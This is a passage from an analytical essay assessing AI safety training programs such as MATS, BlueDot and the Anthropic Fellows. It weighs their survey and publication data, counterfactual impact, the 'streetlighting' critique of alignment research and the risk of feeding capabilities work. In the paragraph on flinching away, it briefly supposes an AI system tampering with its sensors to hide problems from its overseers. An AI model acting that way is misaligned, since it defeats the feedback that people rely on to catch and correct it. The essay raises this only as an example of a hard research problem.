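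In an older survey, from 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs, run from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

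The 78% figure covers only the 72 alumni who replied, 46% of a total of about 157. If 56 of them did alignment work and none of the other 85 alumni did, the true share was 36%, and if all 85 did, it was 90%. People who have left the field are probably less inclined to reply, so 78% is likely too high. MATS said at the time that it was separately looking up where each alumnus had ended up, which would largely solve this problem.

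Those figures also combine quite different situations. MATS followed up the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had not found a job. A third were doing independent research and 22% were taking a PhD. Only 6%, or about two people, worked at a technical safety organisation. All 36 had already done well enough to stay on, yet few had found an employer in the field by December 2024. One respondent to the earlier survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

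Publications are easier to verify than careers. Among the 199 fellows whom MATS tracked from its fifth, sixth and seventh programs, 146 (73%) have published at least one paper. The rate is higher for those who stayed for an extension:

| Program | Left after the main program | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
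| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |

More time in the program probably helps fellows produce papers, since three months is short for a research project. But not everyone gets an extension, and fellows whose projects are going well are more likely to get one. The table cannot separate the effect of extra time from the effect of this selection. For the first program of 2026, the rate was only 12 of 87 because those fellows had had about six months to publish.

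Of the 123 alumni who told MATS in 2025 what they had gained from the program, 32 said it had improved their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. In its commentary, MATS ranks skill below connections and credentials, but skill was the most common answer in its own table. The commentary's ranking is right only if the three answers about connections and credentials are counted together.

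Programs add to what the field can do when fellows learn to do research. If fellows gain only a credential, they may simply get jobs ahead of equally good candidates. The credential still has some value to the field if it helps employers, who rely heavily on trusted colleagues' recommendations, find people they would otherwise have missed.

In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers had been the most valuable part of MATS or a significant one, compared with 72% who said so of mentorship. If fellows learn a lot from each other, the shortage of supervisors may limit training less than it limits hiring.

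### Courses and part-time programs

Shorter programs reach many more people. BlueDot's online courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the organization has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and hundreds of them now work on AI safety. That is a small share of the people trained, but the courses take little time.

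BlueDot Impact also advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, about as many as Erwan thinks work in the whole field, so the figure must cover many jobs outside AI safety or come from a narrower group of graduates.

BlueDot's record for its 2022 alignment course is more informative. By a 2024 follow-up, 123 graduates (37%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. BlueDot compared the 105 newcomers' survey answers with the career plans they had described in 2022, and estimated that 20 of them would not have been in the field without the course. That is 16% of the 123, somewhat above the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed in its own estimate of BlueDot's effect. BlueDot's estimate still depends on graduates judging correctly what they would otherwise have done.

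ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment experiments. It runs for four to five weeks in London and pays for participants' travel, accommodation and meals. Applicants need to know Python and basic mathematics. Larkin describes it as a way into the research programs rather than a research program itself. ARENA publishes its full curriculum, so people it rejects can study the same material on their own.

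AI Safety Camp and SPAR give people a part-time research project, so participants can find out whether the work suits them without quitting a job or a degree. They are also easier to get into. Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that part-time remote programs accept nearly 20% of applicants, compared with 3 to 10% at selective full-time programs.

Fewer people move from one of these programs to the next than the usual description of the field suggests. Among 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and the governance institute GovAI, 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did another afterwards. Among the 218 from MATS, 15.1% had done another beforehand and 6.9% did another afterwards. MATS shared 13 people with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. Most fellows evidently arrive from outside the fellowship system, although many may have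 taken a course or belonged to a student group.

ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, looks more like an early step, since 20.2% of its alumni went on to another fellowship. Some people may need six months of support rather than three, so a second fellowship is not necessarily wasteful. But the overlap makes totals across programs unreliable. If someone takes a BlueDot course, does ERA and then MATS, and joins Apollo, all three programs can count that person as a success, and a donor who adds up their reports will count one researcher three times.

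### Programs run by AI companies

AI companies now train newcomers too, and they can hire the ones they like. The Anthropic Fellows program lasts four months and gives each fellow an Anthropic mentor and about $15,000 a month for computing. Larkin puts the acceptance rate at about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications.

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from it, including Petri, a tool for auditing models. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety, and others took safety jobs elsewhere. If the 35% rate held for all 200, Anthropic would have hired about 70 fellows, more than the 40 safety researchers McAleese said it had in 2025.

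The first group had only 10 to 15 members, and more than 80% of them produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The lower rate since then may mean that quality fell as the program grew, or just that recent fellows have not finished writing. The program has also broadened. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, so future hiring figures may cover much more than safety.

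These results are good for Anthropic, which gets to watch a candidate work for four months before making an offer. Their value to the field is less clear, because Anthropic could have filled many of those jobs without a fellowship, perhaps with people who would otherwise be doing safety research elsewhere.

OpenAI has its own Safety Fellowship, with applications due in May 2026, according to Postbot Blog's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship*. Its fellows have had little time to build careers.

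In late 2026 Anthropic began something much closer to the plan that Yudkowsky criticised. The Anthropic Residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research, and they need no background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks to six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic reasons that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often already excel at both. Yudkowsky's premise 4 is nearly the opposite, since he expects such people to be unable to tell good alignment work from bad. Anthropic doesn't assume that residents will arrive knowing the field, and will give each of them a mentor and time for self-study. Applications closed on 22 November, so there are no results yet.

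### What would have happened anyway

All these figures describe what people did after a program. A donor needs to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. If 80 of 100 fellows end up in AI safety and 65 of them would have got there anyway, the program added 15 researchers, and a donor who credits it with 80 will overestimate its effect more than fivefold.

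Many fellows would probably have become researchers anyway. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18 and selects for qualities that help people succeed as researchers. In its data on its eighth and ninth programs, fellows' publication record when they applied was the best single predictor of whether they published afterwards. Many were also highly motivated. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, when the most recent program the survey covered had paid $4,800 a month. The money may have mattered more to the other 70%, though some of them would have accepted less.

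Programs have asked participants directly about their effect. In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines two very different answers. On timing, 14% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. Getting a researcher started half a year early is useful, but much less so than adding one who would never have joined the field.

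A few alumni thought MATS had set them back. One said it had made them feel out of place in the field and slowed their involvement. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was good. Neither effect would show up in a count of alumni who now have safety jobs.

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a large gap between their later careers would mostly reflect the program. Researchers in the Netherlands made this comparison for an early-career research grant and found that the losers were as likely to stay in academia as the winners. Someone who looked only at the winners might have concluded that the grant kept them in academia.

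Alignment fellowships could affect people's careers more than academic grants do. Someone who applies for an academic grant usually has an academic career already, while a fellowship applicant may be choosing between AI safety and a job in finance, and a rejection could lead them to take the finance job. But people determined enough to apply may keep trying until they find a way into the field.

No alignment program appears to have published such a comparison, but MATS has much of what it needs to make one. It has records on 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, including whether any mentor ranked them. MATS could take the last applicant each mentor accepted and the first that mentor rejected, then look up both a year or two later. It could use public profiles, so it wouldn't need rejected applicants to answer a survey.

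With about 100 mentors, one summer might provide close to 100 pairs. If 80% of the accepted group and 60% of the rejected group were then working in AI safety, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. That is enough to detect a large effect, but MATS would have to combine many programs to detect a gap of five points. Mentors may also have good reasons for preferring one candidate to the next, so the comparison would be more reliable if they marked the candidates they found too close to call and let MATS choose between them at random.

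Another difficulty is that many applicants who narrowly miss MATS will probably find a place elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters meant to redirect rejected applicants and help them improve. The comparison would therefore measure how much better MATS is than an applicant's next option. A donor deciding whether to expand MATS would want to know that, but the result would understate the effect of having fellowships at all.

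## Whether the programs' research helps with alignment

Even if such a comparison showed that MATS creates many new researchers, their research might do little for alignment. John Wentworth thinks this is true of most of the field. His December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", which means working on problems because they are easy to make progress on, not because they matter most. The word comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

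### Wentworth's postmortem

In the postmortem, Wentworth asks how the field came to be streetlighting. He does not try to prove there that it is, and links to earlier essays for that argument.

Wentworth's main explanation for streetlighting, or working on easy problems instead of the ones that matter, is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months in a program such as MATS. Alice works on ELK, the subject of ARC's prize contest. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is producing something, but can hardly tell whether it will help humanity survive. After many such cases,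 people like Bob make up most of the field. Wentworth notes that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so selection could lead a field to streetlight, but it doesn't show that alignment research has done so.

He suspects that companies choose ideas in a similar way, and that a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will adopt whichever theory of safety is easiest to reconcile with that goal.

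Selection does not explain why individual newcomers drift towards easy problems so early, so Wentworth adds a second model, which he calls flinching away. In his example, Carol starts on ELK and notices that a system could tamper with its sensors, which would hide problems and remove the feedback she relies on. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier within seconds. She finds a reason only afterwards, perhaps that the easier version will still help a little, or that near-term AI will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that if someone argues her out of one reason, she will soon find another. The model is hard to test because a researcher with a good reason for choosing the easier problem would look just like Carol.

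Wentworth mainly blames recruiting through effective altruism student clubs. He thinks they bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who lack the skill to find a way into the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explained that he chose physicists less for raw intelligence than for the applied mathematics they know, because people usually find a way into a problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that work there. He has only an undergraduate degree and thinks self-study can supply most of this knowledge, but he has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would also keep the physicists mostly apart from the existing field, so that its rewards do not draw them towards easy problems.

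Wentworth and Yudkowsky both think the field rewards the appearance of progress, but they disagree about outside experts. Yudkowsky expects these experts not to know what the real difficulties are. Wentworth reports that physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see immediately how to approach them. If Wentworth is right, a funder could do well by paying for the right experts. His evidence comes mainly from people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. They chose to attend, so they may not be typical of physicists who come for the money.

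A French field-builder who replied to him had tried something similar and been disappointed. The field-builder had held a symposium on alignment for medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities, but recalled that the people who succeeded in the field over the long run were instead those who were motivated, reasoned carefully and shared their work online. This is one person's recollection, without numbers, and the recruits were younger than postdocs, but it does describe a failed attempt, which Yudkowsky did not.

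The same organiser thought that Scott Aaronson's work at OpenAI had not really helped, because Aaronson had used familiar techniques from his previous field. But Wentworth hopes physicists will do the same with techniques from theirs. Whether this counts as streetlighting depends on which problem the researchers apply the techniques to.

### The case for working on easier problems

One critical reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly choosing problems they can make progress on. If one problem matters ten times as much as another but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, the researcher should choose the easier one. This reasoning holds if each result makes AI somewhat safer, but not if the easier results are worthless until somebody solves the hard problem. Wentworth believes the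 second, and most of his critics believe something closer to the first.

The reviewer also said that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. MATS reported that, of its winter 2023–24 participants, 48% were studying for a degree, 17% had a master's as their highest qualification and 10% had a PhD. These figures only partly settle the question. Few participants had finished the training Wentworth wants, but the 48% includes both undergraduates and doctoral students, and the doctoral students may be close to finishing it. The student clubs also find some of the kind of people he is looking for. Ryan Kidd helped run an effective altruism group while doing a physics PhD, and Wentworth then mentored him at MATS.

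Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, accepted that most alignment work might be streetlighting (working on easy problems instead of important ones) but denied that this condemns the field. Gao argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao cited AI itself, where some language researchers long held that neural networks only matched surface patterns and made no progress on real understanding. They had a point about the networks' weaknesses, but the networks kept improving, and the approaches that aimed directly at understanding did no better.

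Wentworth replied that the most popular work in alignment is poor, which is worse than the field having a lot of poor work. Gao answered that the same had been true in AI, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed the first paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. This is a good reply to the claim that a field is lost if its most popular work is poor, but it does not show that alignment has an equivalent of GPT-2. AI researchers also had an advantage, since anyone could see whether a bigger model wrote better text.

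The two came closer to agreeing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Wentworth said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He dismissed most of the other work Gao defended, including research on overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, as basically useless for aligning such systems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD and wants more theoretical research, thought Wentworth was dismissing a lot of solid work without having followed it closely.

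Some evidence from MATS supports Wentworth's selection model. One mentor found most of the projects at a MATS poster session fairly shallow. The mentor thought that visible results help fellows' careers more than time spent thinking, even when mentors want them to think. The mentor had therefore begun choosing people who would be happy to produce nothing visible for three months. Fellows can work this way within MATS, but only with a mentor who wants them to.

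### Singular learning theory as a test case

Timaeus, which MATS lists among the organisations its alumni co-founded, is a useful case for both sides. It applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, to the way networks change during training. A network has many possible solutions to its task, and the theory describes which of them an idealised learner will prefer. To a first approximation, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

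*nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures how complex it is. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a *λ* of 5, while a complex one has an error of 0.09 and a *λ* of 50. With 10,000 examples the simple solution wins, and with 100,000 the complex one does. A network could therefore switch from one kind of solution to another as it learns. Two solutions with the same error can also have different values of *λ*, so measuring it might reveal a change that tests of behaviour would miss.

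Wentworth judges work by whether it is general enough to stay relevant after the rest of the problem has been solved. A theory of how training shapes networks is more likely to meet that standard than a fix for one model's bad behavior. Wentworth called the singular learning theorists' direction useful, though he saw more value in what they might add to interpretability than in calculating *λ*. So a program he criticises helped produce founders whose research he thinks is worthwhile. The case also fits his view about skill, because the theory rests on algebraic geometry, which few undergraduates know.

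It does not show that the research will help with alignment. Companies do not train their models the way the idealised learner learns, and a low *λ* would show that a solution is simple but not that it is honest.

### Whether MATS can recognise talent

A program could manage without agreement on which research matters if it could recognise people likely to do it well. MATS's May 2026 analysis of its own selection, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, compares applicants' scores on a coding test with whether they were admitted and, if so, how mentors rated their work. It covers three programs from winter 2024–25 to early 2026. The test predicted admission fairly well. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the program. But scores did not predict mentors' ratings. The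 correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, based on 57 to 71 fellows per program.

Using more of the application helped somewhat. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The two higher figures come from programs in which reviewers had also scored applicants on qualities such as research independence and publication record, so reviewers may notice something that a coding test doesn't measure. But the samples were small, and with about 60 fellows and seven or more measures, even random numbers would appear to explain over 10% of the variation.

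These weak results partly reflect range restriction: a measure predicts less within a group that has already been selected on it. Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, so height doesn't help much in predicting which of them is best, even though it strongly affects who can play professionally. Selection can even hide a real effect, because an applicant who got into MATS with a poor coding score probably had some other strength, such as good research ideas, that would also raise the mentor's rating.

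Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour engineering test for applicants to a group of MATS projects they run together, and its results have the same problem. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds almost no correlation (0.05) between the 87 results and MATS's overall application score, but all 87 applicants had already cleared several rounds of selection. MATS could learn much more by admitting a few low scorers at random, though each would take a place from someone who looked better.

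Changes to the selection process have not clearly improved the intake. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for four successive programs. In 2025, Kidd cited rising mentor ratings, but the first three averages, the only ones he could have known, show no steady rise. Keeping the average steady while growing is still an achievement if mentors' standards stayed the same, but they may have changed if mentors were comparing fellows with each other.

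MATS can probably screen out weak applicants, but it can't predict which of the strong ones will do best. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about identifying the best researchers in advance. It gives much less support to his claim that nobody can recognise good work once it exists, because mentors watch fellows for months before rating them.

Mentors' ratings of fellows can't be used to answer a critic who doubts the mentors. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in these scores, so a high score mostly means that the mentor thought well of the fellow. MATS also chose additional mentors partly by how advisers rated them. If Wentworth is right about the field, mentors who work on tractable problems instead of important ones will give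 high scores to fellows who do the same well, and predicting those scores better would only help MATS select more fellows of this kind.

### Whether the programs speed up AI

Some critics think the programs do harm because some trainees go on to make AI more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) was working or interning on capabilities, compared with about 35 on alignment or control.

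Later figures are higher. MATS has since said that eight alumni work in safety for every one who works on capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS says, about 10% work on capabilities. Christopher Clay, who compiled data on 647 people from nine fellowships, estimated that 4.5% of them, or about 30, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay made this estimate quickly. It may include people who don't work on capabilities, and it leaves out people who do capabilities work elsewhere.

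Whether this leakage matters depends on the size of each field. In the earlier example of 10,000 people in capabilities and 1,000 in safety, a program that adds 500 to each increases capabilities work by 5% and safety work by 50%. If dangerous AI arrives after a fixed amount of capabilities work, the program would bring it about 5% sooner, but safety researchers would do 43% more work before then. On the same assumptions, a program that sends eight people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities does more good than harm if its safety recruits are more than one eightieth as useful as existing safety researchers.

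The example assumes that recruits to capabilities are no better than average, that extra people can make up for lost time, and that safety work does not itself speed up AI. The last assumption is the most doubtful. One commenter argued that methods which align only today's systems may help companies build stronger systems without leading to methods that can align those. If all 500 safety recruits did work of that kind, they would count towards capabilities instead, and the ratio would worsen from 10:1 to 11:1. So how many recruits end up in capabilities work matters less than whether Wentworth is right about the research.

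Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, was less confident than Bergal that early field-building did enough good to outweigh its part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka found it plausible, though not obvious, that field-building had done far more harm than good. But people trying to work out what to do about AI now turn to a community that has publicly worried about the problem for years, and this may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

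Habryka thinks we can predict which programs will do harm from where they send people. In his view, the harmful ones mostly send people to places whose incentives favour building more powerful AI, while good programs put them where they are rewarded for helping others understand what is happening. The fellowships at AI companies look worst by this standard, even if every fellow joins a safety team.

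### Whether AI will overtake the trainees

The programs also have to produce researchers before AI can replace those researchers. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that about half the people starting on AI safety in the next year would never do research as well as the best AI systems, and would already spend less on the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the danger, so it matters less if AI overtakes them at research.

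Bergal had answered a similar question about how soon advanced AI might arrive. She thought the chance of it arriving soon was some reason to do less with school pupils, but said that many other people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

A year may be too long if AI improves quickly. The commenter who predicted that newcomers would fall behind also expected them to struggle to find mentors and collaborators, because those people gain little from working with someone who can't contribute to research. This could hold back even people whose main value lies outside research, though the commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications work.

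AI may also help newcomers catch up. The person who replied argued that the most capable recruits will already be using AI models to improve their abilities, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful. The first commenter agreed about the five years, but expected the work to become managing a group of AI agents. In that commenter's view, another agent could soon replace any manager who lacked some background in AI safety.

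If so, training programs would do more good by teaching people to understand the problem than by teaching them to run experiments. Kidd has suggested that mentors may increasingly look for knowledge of AI safety strategy as AI takes over the experimental work.
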